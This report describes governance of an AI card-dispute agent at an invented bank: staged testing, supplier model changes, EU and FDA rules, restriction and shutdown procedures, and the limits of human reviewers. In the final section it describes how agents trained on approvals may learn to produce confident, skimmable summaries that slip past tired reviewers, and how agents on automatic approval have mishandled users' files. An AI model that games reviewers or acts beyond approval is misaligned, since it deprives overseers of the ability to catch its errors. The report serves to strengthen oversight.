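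The bank should compare results case by case as well as in total. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, describes both approaches for measuring how a modified model's behaviour has changed. If the old and new models each fail 15 of the 500 cases, the totals match, but the new model's failures could include every foreign-currency dispute.

When a bank tests a new model on saved records, the model may try to open a document that the old one never opened, and the bank will have no saved copy of it. Keeping a read-only copy of the whole customer file from the date of the original case solves this.

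#### Parallel running

The new model then receives every live dispute at the same time as the old one, but software holds back the new model's payments and letters so that only the old model's decisions reach customers. Reviewers read the cases where the two models disagree, without knowing which model made which decision.

Suppose the models disagree on 150 of 10,000 cases over five days. Reviewers find that the old model was seriously wrong in 60 and the new one in 30, and that either decision was defensible in the other 60. The cases where the models agree don't affect the comparison, because both models are right or both are wrong. The new model therefore makes 30 fewer seriously wrong decisions per 10,000 cases, which lowers the rate of serious errors by 0.3 percentage points.

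The standard error of that difference is √(60 + 30)/10,000, or about 0.095 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points. Reviewing 150 disagreements takes 30 hours. If the bank instead compared separate random samples from each model, it would need to review nearly 19,000 cases per model to be as precise.

Disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both models make, so the random reviews have to continue. The disagreements also concern only refunds and refusals, so the bank needs its fixed rules to check the new model's letters and the records it opened. Because nobody receives those letters, parallel running can't show how customers would respond to them.

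#### A small live share

Schnurr describes how AI companies commonly test updates by sending randomly chosen users to the new version. The bank could send a random 5% of its disputes (100 a day) to the new version and have people review all of them. This would add 20 staff hours a day to the 40 that the ordinary reviews take.

Starting with a small live share means that far fewer customers suffer if the new model is bad. Suppose its true rate of serious errors is 3%. The cumulative sum described earlier needs about 380 reviewed cases to detect this. In the small live share, those cases take four days and contain about 11 serious errors, all of which reviewers see and can correct. With the model in full service and only a tenth of cases reviewed, detection would take two days, but the agent would make about 114 serious errors and reviewers would see only about 11 of them.

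Complaints are of little use at this stage because there would be too few of them. The new model would refuse about 300 disputes in ten days. If 1% of refused customers complain within a week, the bank would expect three complaints.

It would be better to include vulnerable customers in the bank's trial and have staff check each decision about them before it takes effect. Leaving them out would protect them for ten days, but then expose all of them at once to an agent that nobody had tested on their cases.

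#### Full service

The bank can switch back only if the old version still runs, so it should keep the old model, instructions and rules ready as a set until the 30 days are over. It should also decide in advance who finishes the disputes the new model has started handling. Switching back stops further errors but does not recover refunds already paid. If the 30 days go well, the new results become the baseline.

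### Changes made by the model's supplier

The staged release assumes that the bank chooses when to change the model, but a supplier can change it without the bank's agreement. FINOS lists several things a supplier might alter without telling customers, including the model itself, hidden instructions added to every request, the hardware, and the precision of the model's stored numbers. Any of these changes can affect an agent's answers.

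Many suppliers let customers keep using a dated version of a model after a newer one comes out. This prevents the most disruptive surprise, an unexpected change of model, and gives the bank a definite version to test. The supplier may still change the hidden instructions, the equipment or the software that runs the model, and a software update alone changed the verdicts of Mohammadi's judge. The bank also misses later improvements, and the supplier will eventually withdraw the old version, forcing the bank to move on the supplier's timetable.

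If the bank ran a model on its own machines, it would control the model and the software around it. But it would have to maintain the model itself, and choose one whose developer allows it to be run this way.

Most banks will rely on a contract instead. The bank could ask for:

- notice of any change to the model, hidden instructions, filters or default settings
- access to the new version during the notice period
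- continued access to the old version for some months after the switch
- a dated record of changes, so that investigators can match a fault to its cause.

The notice period has to be longer than the tests. The replay set, parallel running and small live share take about 16 working days, so two weeks' notice would force the bank to skip some of the testing. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company. Its practical choices are then to accept a weaker contract, choose another supplier or give the agent less authority.

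Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and other help it will give. But Schnurr notes that the Act largely doesn't specify how companies should tell one another about modifications, so they still have to negotiate any notice period.

A contract can't replace the bank's own tests. A supplier with thousands of customers has little idea how each one uses its model, and could honestly describe an update as minor when it makes the bank's agent refuse more fraud victims. The supplier might also fail to give the notice it promised, so the bank still has to watch for unannounced changes.

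### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

In the EU, a change to a high-risk system can have legal consequences as well. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it does either of two things:

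- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy or human oversight.
- It changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The law treats a substantially modified system as new, so it needs another conformity assessment. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* requires this even if the same organisation keeps using the system. Whoever makes the modification becomes the provider. A bank that bought a credit-scoring agent and substantially modified it would take on the provider's duties, once those duties apply.

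The card-dispute agent probably stays outside these rules unless the bank gives it more authority. Nannini and colleagues class customer-service agents that process refunds as high-risk only if they are part of credit or insurance decisions. Letting the agent decide whether customers who dispute many payments should keep their credit cards might count as assessing creditworthiness. Splitting the work between two agents would not necessarily avoid the rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their joint actions serve a high-risk purpose.

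Even for a single, deliberate change, it is unclear what counts as substantial. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model inside a recruitment system and significantly alters its accuracy. Whether this is substantial depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated. It also depends on which part of the Act is applied. The Act's definition refers to a change that affects compliance, while the explanatory text in Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. Almost any new model may affect an agent's accuracy, so the recital's wording would cover far more updates.

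Gradual change is even harder to classify, because the test compares a system before and after an identifiable change, and an agent that accumulates notes has no single point of change. The Act exempts changes in systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them. A provider can plan for an agent to remember past cases, but it can hardly specify what the agent will remember or how those memories will affect its decisions.

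Small edits can also add up to a substantial change. Suppose the bank edits a credit agent's instructions ten times, and each edit adds 0.1 percentage points to a serious-error rate that starts at 1%. Five days of parallel running would usually miss each increase, so every edit would look like routine maintenance, but together they would double the rate to 2%. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic reassessment of whether small updates have become substantial in combination, though this would add to companies' costs. The bank can protect itself by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

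An agent's purpose may also change without anyone deciding to change it. A general assistant with access to personnel files might start ranking job candidates as a step towards a broader goal. Schnurr argues that the Act's rule on changes of purpose suits deliberate decisions and fits this case badly. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

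### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way to handle planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer normally sends the agency a new submission before significantly altering a device. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance, as RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* explains. The manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its original submission and can then make the changes in the plan without asking permission each time.

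The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this approach to devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. In slides on a related draft for all devices, the FDA says the testing methods should include predefined acceptance criteria.

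For example, the maker of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could require the retrained version to find at least as many tumours in a fixed set of scans as the old version, with no more false alarms. The maker could release the retrained version if it met this requirement. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use.

A bank could write a similar plan for its agent:

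| Part of the plan | Entry for the card-dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A newer model from the same supplier, or edits to the wording of letters |
| Testing | The four stages of release, with limits fixed beforehand |
| Effects | Likely harms to customers and how the bank would put them right |
| Outside the plan | New tools, a higher refund limit or a new customer group |

There is a strong case for having the committee approve a plan for changes in advance. If it had to approve every edit, it would either delay useful repairs or start approving them without reading the evidence. With a plan, it considers the difficult questions once, and the head of disputes can then release changes that pass the tests. EU law leaves room for something similar, because a change that the provider planned and assessed at the outset is not a substantial modification.

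However, agents fit the FDA's approach less well than scanners do. According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the agency's draft for all devices said that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A device maker that retrains its own software knows what it changed, but a bank that receives a new model from a supplier may know only the model's name. The bank can specify the tests in detail but not the modification. The FDA would probably reject "a newer model from the same supplier" as too vague.

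Agents are also harder to test than systems that read scans. Experts can establish whether a scan shows a tumour and reuse that answer to test every later version. With a new model, a bank's agent may settle a dispute in a way that nobody considered when writing the tests, so the bank has to judge the method as well as the refund. Even a well-specified plan covers only one system at a time. In Schnurr's hospital, for example, the update that might have disrupted the ward alarms was part of an approved plan.

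The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. Britain's financial regulators don't approve individual agents in this way, so the bank's own committee would decide how broad the permitted changes are and how strict the criteria are. The validation team should therefore be able to reject the plan itself, and the plan should have an expiry date so that someone has to reconsider the permitted changes even if every release has met the criteria.

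## Escalation, restriction and shutdown

Alarms from control charts and staged releases protect customers only once someone restricts the agent. The bank therefore has to decide in advance who receives each alarm, how quickly they must respond and what they may do without approval.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012 is a well-documented case of warnings that led to no action, though it involved conventional trading software, not an AI agent. The broker, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong.

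Days earlier, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed orders. The eighth still held an old function, out of use since 2003, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order. While handling 212 customer orders, the router kept trading until Knight held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

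Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01, that named the router and described an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so they had to know the limit already.

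Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team searched for the fault while the system kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

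The card-dispute agent could not lose money nearly that fast, because its permissions limit refunds to £400,000 a day. But the bank could easily repeat Knight's mistake by sending the results of a good control chart to a dashboard that nobody is required to read.

### One decision or the whole system

A reviewer who overturns an agent's wrongful refusal helps one customer, but the agent can refuse the next one for the same bad reason. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, and adds a third type, compliance oversight. In real-time oversight, people correct or halt single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people review many cases together and change the system or the way staff use it,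 for example by retraining a model whose performance has drifted. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

People in each role follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, but they also need to pass information to one another. A radiologist who notices the same mistake in several reports can correct each one but probably can't retrain the model, so she has to tell someone who can. When a serious error occurs at the bank, staff should likewise correct that customer's case, and the error should also count towards the tolerance band that governs the agent.

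Gaube and colleagues list what people need before they can intervene, including authority, relevant skills, a correct understanding of the situation and willingness to act. Without these, an institution can hold people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The bank can avoid this by giving every alarm to one named person.

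### From alarm to restriction

Suppose a supplier updates the card-dispute agent's document-reading tool, and the tool starts returning blank text for photographed receipts. The agent treats the blank text as missing evidence and refuses the claims. Its rate of serious errors rises from 1% to 3%, and about two days later, at 2 pm on a Tuesday, the cumulative sum triggers an alarm.

The alarm goes to the disputes team's duty manager, who had no part in building the agent. She has 15 minutes to acknowledge it. If she doesn't, the software calls her deputy, and if neither has answered after 30 minutes, it restricts the agent. These times are illustrative. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests using a responsibility matrix to record who is responsible at each stage. The bank should extend the matrix to nights, weekends and holidays.

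The duty manager may restrict or stop the agent alone, without proving that the alarm is right. The head of disputes and the validation team must both agree before the agent's powers are restored. This difference makes sense because the bank can undo a mistaken restriction the same day, while a wrongly refused customer may give up and never complain. The cumulative sum also produces a false alarm only about once every 215 days. The bank must not penalise the duty manager for a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, or she will learn to wait for more evidence.

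The person overseeing the agent should restrict it before anyone tries to diagnose the fault. Knight Capital's engineers tried to diagnose their fault first, and by acting on a wrong guess about the cause, they spread the problem to seven more servers.

### Graded responses

The table lists steps the duty manager can take short of shutting the agent down, each tied to the behaviour standard. With only an off switch, she would have to choose between doing nothing and sending 2,000 disputes a day to staff.

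| Result that triggers the response | Response | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five serious errors in the day's 200 reviews | Closer sampling: 400 reviews the next day | All its normal work |
| Three to five, mostly refunds that customers weren't owed | Lower limits: £50 instead of £200 | Pay small refunds and propose larger ones |
| Six or more, or a cumulative-sum alarm | Approval of every action | Act only after a member of staff agrees |
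| Six or more, with a possible fault in the payment or letter tools | Drafting only | Recommend a decision, which staff carry out in their own systems |
| 10% or more of vulnerable customers kept from staff | Manual handling of disputes that may involve vulnerability | Settle other disputes |
| One refund to a stranger's account | Full stop | Nothing |

Closer sampling suits the investigation band because an agent performing as agreed will fall in that band by chance about one day in three. A lower limit reduces the cost of undeserved refunds but does not help customers the agent wrongly refuses. Approval differs from drafting in that the agent's own tools still make the payment once a person agrees, so a fault in those tools could still affect an approved payment.

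Manual handling works best when the bank knows which cases the fault affects. Software would have to route those cases to staff before they reach the agent, perhaps by searching for words such as "bereavement", because the agent has just proved bad at recognising them. Only the full shutdown is automatic in every case, because software can compare two account numbers faster and more reliably than a person can respond to a phone call.

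Restrictions should usually start broad and narrow as staff learn more. On Tuesday afternoon nobody knows why errors have risen, so the duty manager requires approval for every action. By the evening, reviewers notice that most of the wrongful refusals involve photographs. The bank can then send disputes with photographs to staff and, after checking the rest, let the agent resume its ordinary work.

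### The Financial Stability Board's forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists six common forms of human oversight. An institution can use several at once.

| Form | What it means | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Staff approve each refund and refusal during a restriction |
| Human-on-the-loop | People step in periodically or when necessary | The agent passes doubtful cases to staff |
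| AI-in-the-loop | AI supports the people who monitor the system, for example by alerting them | A judge model flags cases for reviewers |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | The risk committee sets the £200 limit |
| Kill switch | People halt the system or reduce what it can do | The duty manager stops the agent |
| Contestability | People can appeal against a result | A refused customer asks for a new decision |

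In the draft, "kill switch" covers both complete shutdown, which firms already use for trading algorithms, and a gradual transfer of work from the system to people. Most of the graded responses therefore count as kill switches, although they leave the agent running.

The FSB advises firms to define triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance measures or users' requests. The draft gives no figures for these triggers or for its thresholds. Under the bank's tolerance bands, the bank moves from human-on-the-loop to human-in-the-loop oversight when reviewers find six serious errors. A customer who asks for a person triggers the same move for her own case. The bank should also count these requests, because a jump from 40 a day to 120 could be an early sign that something is wrong with the agent.

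### Actions already under way

When the duty manager restricts the agent, some disputes will be half finished. A refund may be waiting in the payment queue, or the agent may have promised a customer £80 in a letter without yet paying it. The bank's software should hold every action that has not taken effect and list the state of each case. Staff then release, change or cancel each held action, starting with the cases closest to a legal deadline.

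Cancelling everything would be simpler but could break promises the bank has already made. Letting everything finish would defeat the purpose of stopping, particularly if the queue contains the payments that caused the alarm.

Requests already in the queue may still go through after the bank removes the agent's login, because another system could have accepted them. Many programs also retry failed requests automatically, so a payment that the bank blocked at 2 pm might go through at 3 pm. Each refund therefore needs its own reference number, and the payment system should reject a second payment with the same number. Otherwise, staff might settle a dispute by hand and the agent might pay it again once it is back in service. The bank can find such problems by practising a shutdown on a normal working day, the kind of test that Stephen T asked the FSB to require.

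### How many customers a fault reaches

The bank can estimate how many serious errors a fault will cause before the agent stops:

exposure = cases per day × error rate × (time to detect + time to decide and stop)

Suppose the cumulative sum takes 1.9 days to detect a 3% error rate, and the bank takes another four hours, or about 0.17 days, to decide on a shutdown and carry it out. If the agent works around the clock, the exposure is 2,000 × 0.03 × 2.07, or about 124 customers. About 41 of them would have suffered a serious error even at the accepted 1% rate, so the fault accounts for the other 83.

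About 114 of the 124 errors occur before the alarm and ten during the four hours afterwards. The table compares ways to reduce the total. Each detection method uses an alarm limit that keeps false alarms about 215 days apart.

| Change | Extra cost | Serious errors before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 124 |
| Stop within one hour of the alarm | A duty rota and authority given in advance | 117 |
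| Review 400 random cases a day | 40 staff hours a day | 75 |
| Run a cumulative sum on a judge model's flags for all 2,000 cases | About six hours of computing a day, plus checks on the judge | 62 |
| Check all cases with a fixed rule that recognises the fault | Almost nothing | 27 |

Responding faster takes few resources but saves only seven customers here. The judge model is the best value against an unknown fault because it saves more customers than 200 extra human reviews a day and needs far less staff time. This calculation assumes that the accuracy of the judge described earlier stays constant. Because a change in the judge could cause a false alarm, staff should read a sample of the flags soon after the restriction.

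A fixed rule costs least and saves the most customers, but it only works for faults that someone has anticipated. The bank could easily have flagged every blank result from the document reader but did not.

Response time matters much more when nobody is on duty. If the alarm came at 6 pm on a Friday and no one saw it until 9 am on Monday, the agent would make about 158 further serious errors, more than it had made before the alarm. Response time also matters for faults that software detects immediately. If a fault sent every refund to the wrong account, a four-hour delay would misdirect about 233 of the day's 1,400 refunds.

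A smaller decline can harm more people because it takes longer to detect. The cumulative sum takes about 19 days to detect a rise to 1.5%. The agent would make about 575 serious errors before the bank stopped it, 192 more than at the accepted rate. The bank could reasonably spend more on detecting small declines than on responding to large ones minutes sooner.

### When stopping causes harm

Stopping an agent also harms the people who depend on its service. Suppose the bank has 2,000 disputes to settle in a day and can call on 35 trained people, who have about 250 working hours between them. If settling a dispute from scratch takes half an hour, they can settle 500 and leave 1,500 customers waiting. If checking one of the agent's drafts takes 12 minutes, they can settle 1,250 and leave 750 waiting. Limiting the agent to drafting is therefore a much less disruptive fallback than stopping it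 completely, provided that staff really check the drafts.

A two-day wait for a refund on a jacket usually harms a customer less than a wrongful refusal. But two days may be too long for someone whose rent money has been stolen, and the bank may also miss its legal deadline. Staff should therefore settle unauthorised payments and vulnerable customers' disputes first. If there are 300 of these a day, the 35 staff can handle them all even when the agent is completely stopped. A bank without enough staff to do this should hire more or give its agent less of the work.

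It often helps to restrict only the decisions that cause the harm. The faulty document reader causes wrongful refusals, so the bank could let the agent's refunds through and have staff check its 600 daily refusals. That takes 120 of the 250 staff hours available, so no backlog forms. A benefits office could likewise keep paying the claims its agent approves and have staff decide the rest. This would be the wrong restriction if the agent had started approving fraudulent claims.

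In some settings, switching an agent off is unsafe. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to automated insulin delivery and air traffic control, where a sudden stop could endanger people unless someone is ready to take over. They consider the harm from intervening wrongly, or from failing to intervene, when deciding whether an intervention is feasible. An institution in that position needs a working fallback mode before it launches the agent.

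Fallback staff also lose practice when an agent does most of the work. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends testing whether critical operations stay within an agreed tolerance for disruption in severe but plausible scenarios. It cites a British industry library of such scenarios, whose 2026 edition includes a criminal using AI agents to create staff accounts at a bank. The card-dispute bank should also rehearse a scenario with no attack, in which it has to run for three days without its own agent.

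### Finding and compensating customers

By the time of the alarm, random reviews have found only about eight of the customers harmed by the photograph fault. The bank can find the rest by searching its logs. If about 100 disputes a day include photographed evidence, staff have roughly 207 to recheck, which takes about 41 hours and should uncover all 83 wrongful refusals. The search must go back to the date the supplier updated the document reader.

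Some faults leave no such mark in the logs. If the agent had become harsher towards people who write short claims, staff couldn't find everyone affected by searching a single field. The bank could run the repaired agent on all 1,240 or so refusals from the period and have staff read the cases where its decision differs. If the bank can't tell when the fault began, it should review refusals back to the last date on which it has good evidence that the agent was sound.

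The bank should then pay the customers it wrongly refused, without waiting for them to complain. The Consumer Duty requires firms to put right harm they have caused, including with compensation where appropriate. Refunding the disputed sum may not be enough, because a customer missing £180 could have paid overdraft charges. For unauthorised payments, the Payment Services Regulations require the bank to restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment. The bank should also send each customer a letter that corrects the earlier decision and explains how to claim for any further loss.

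The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, has issued guidance on customer-facing agents. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the CMA expects businesses to fix problems promptly, particularly when they may affect vulnerable people or many customers. Undeserved refunds are less urgent, and the bank should usually bear those losses because it made the mistake and an honest customer may have spent the money.

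### Evidence for a return to service

Before restoring the agent's powers, the bank needs to know what went wrong and show that the repair works. Engineers should first reproduce the fault by giving the old version a photographed receipt and getting a blank result. They should then give the repaired version the same receipt, add several similar cases to the replay set and rerun the whole set.

They should also look for the same weakness elsewhere. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other controls could stop erroneous orders. At the bank, the agent treats a failed tool as proof that evidence is missing. If a merchant's file failed to load, the same weakness could cause the opposite mistake, an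 undeserved refund.

A restriction produces evidence quickly because staff check everything the agent proposes. The bank could lift the restriction if staff find no more than 17 serious errors in 1,000 proposals, a number they can check in a day. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test about 99% of the time, while one with a rate of 3% would pass less than 1% of the time. Requiring 300 proposals with no serious errors would be simpler, but an agent at the accepted 1% rate would fail that test 95% of the time.

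If the investigators find no cause, a good result could mean that the alarm was false or that the fault is intermittent. The bank should then bring the agent back on a small share of cases, as it would with a new model, and keep the restriction on the rest for longer. The head of disputes and the validation team should record the evidence for their decision, including any doubts.

### Reporting failures and near misses

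Firms may also need to report the fault to regulators. The FCA already requires the firms it regulates to tell it anything it would reasonably expect to be told. Legal 500 reports that on 19 October 2026 the FCA said its existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss is an error that a control or good luck stopped before it did harm, such as a blocked refund to a stranger's account.

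Limited searches found no published threshold for what makes an AI failure "significant". The number of customers affected would be a poor test on its own, because wrongly refusing 83 fraud victims could matter more than sending 5,000 badly worded letters. Near misses are even harder to define. If a bank's pre-execution check normally blocks two misdirected refunds a day, reporting each one would give the regulator too much paperwork. A sudden rise to six a day, or one blocked payment that revealed an unknown weakness, would be far more informative.

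On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover reporting serious AI incidents and near misses and ensuring that the serious ones can be reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the government is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving agents. The Cabinet Office said it would examine how organisations can identify, report and learn quickly from near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

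These plans are tentative. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research group, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that incident reporting was still under consideration, with no timetable. She added that the duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services, not on AI companies. Leaving out AI companies would make many reports less useful, because an operator may see that its agent has failed but be unable to find out why the underlying model changed.

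The bill's focus on cyber incidents also limits what it can cover. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) describes a broader test for reporting such incidents at providers of essential and digital services. In March, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about whether the bill's criteria would capture new kinds of failure in autonomous systems, saying that providers would report "more forms of harmful cyber incident" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The card-dispute agent's fault involved no intrusion or data loss, so a rule about cyber incidents might miss it even if the agent had refused thousands of people. The FCA's plan looks more relevant for a bank.

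Months may pass before a report to a regulator leads to advice for other firms. The Financial Stability Board's draft also encourages institutions to share AI incidents, near misses and unusual performance directly, for example through the industry bodies that already share information about cyber threats. Banks may hesitate to admit mistakes to competitors, and they would have to remove customers' details first. But other banks may use the same document reader as the affected bank, and a warning that names the tool and its version could let them check their own refusals the day they receive it.

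## How well human reviewers catch failures

The bank relies on people at nearly every stage of control, from reviewing random cases each day to approving each action while the agent is restricted. These controls weaken if reviewers miss errors. If the agent made serious errors in 3% of cases, enough to restrict it, but reviewers noticed only 40% of them, the bank would record an error rate of 1.2%, which calls only for an investigation. The cumulative sum would rarely raise an alarm either.

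### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise machines. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the routine work lose practice and know less about what the machine is doing, so they are poorly prepared to take over when it fails. Bainbridge added that even motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

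The argument applies to the card-dispute team. A clerk who used to settle disputes all day now reads decisions the agent has already made, and about 99 in 100 contain no serious error.

There is little research on how well human reviewers catch failures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The best recent experiments involve programmers and office workers, so their figures are only a rough guide to how well a bank's reviewers would do.

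### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two it contained a silent defect, meaning one that passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

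Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they got the code wrong as when they got it right, so the bank would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so this doesn't prove that slower reading finds more faults. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that the bank should choose reviewers for their knowledge of disputes.

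A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

No group in the experiment checked the same code believing that a person had written it, so the experiment can't show how many misses came from trusting the agent and how many from the difficulty of the defects. That difficulty varied widely, with participants fixing 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

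Bank reviewers may do worse because they see faults much less often. The agent's code was faulty in four of every six tasks in the experiment, compared with about one in 100 cases at the bank. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

### Loss of skill

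The clearest field evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI. The share of these unaided colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

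This was an observational study, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. The AI also only marked images and took no actions of its own. Still, the study measured professionals doing real work, and the drop appeared within months. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but people can't always tell, so a bank that waits for its reviewers to complain that they are out of practice could easily wait too long.

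### Alert fatigue

People who receive many warnings tend to pay less attention to each one. Ancker and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013 in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in an appointment. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient.

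The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how often they accepted reminders. If this holds for the bank, hiring more reviewers would help less than removing repeated and unnecessary alerts. The study measured acceptance, though, and clinicians may have been right to dismiss some reminders.

For AI agents, the evidence comes mostly from failures that users reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted with automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems.

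Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. The bank can easily avoid the second problem. A prompt that asks a reviewer to approve a £180 refund should also show whether the shop has sent proof of delivery.

### Routine approval

Reviewers may also approve requests out of habit, even when the prompt is informative. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

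*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped approving every step so they could watch for the steps that mattered.

A business can support that kind of attention by asking reviewers for fewer approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. The bank's pre-execution check similarly reduces requests for approval by paying straightforward refunds automatically and leaving doubtful cases to reviewers.

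### "AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in their August position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They accept that agents need human oversight, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, but argue that current systems make this oversight unreliable and that doing it gradually makes people worse at it.

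A reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, tool calls and written reasoning, which arrive faster than she can read them. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. As the agent does more of the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes less able to notice the agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve their work. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, later versions may produce more such summaries, which would give reviewers even less reason to look closely. The bank should therefore tune its agent on approvals only after someone has independently checked a sample of them.

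The paper has no experiment of its own, but it cites experiments, such as the coding study, that directly support its claim that people miss agents' errors. Its claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it over time has less direct support, such as the fall in detection among the Polish doctors. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that finding has little bearing on checking refunds.

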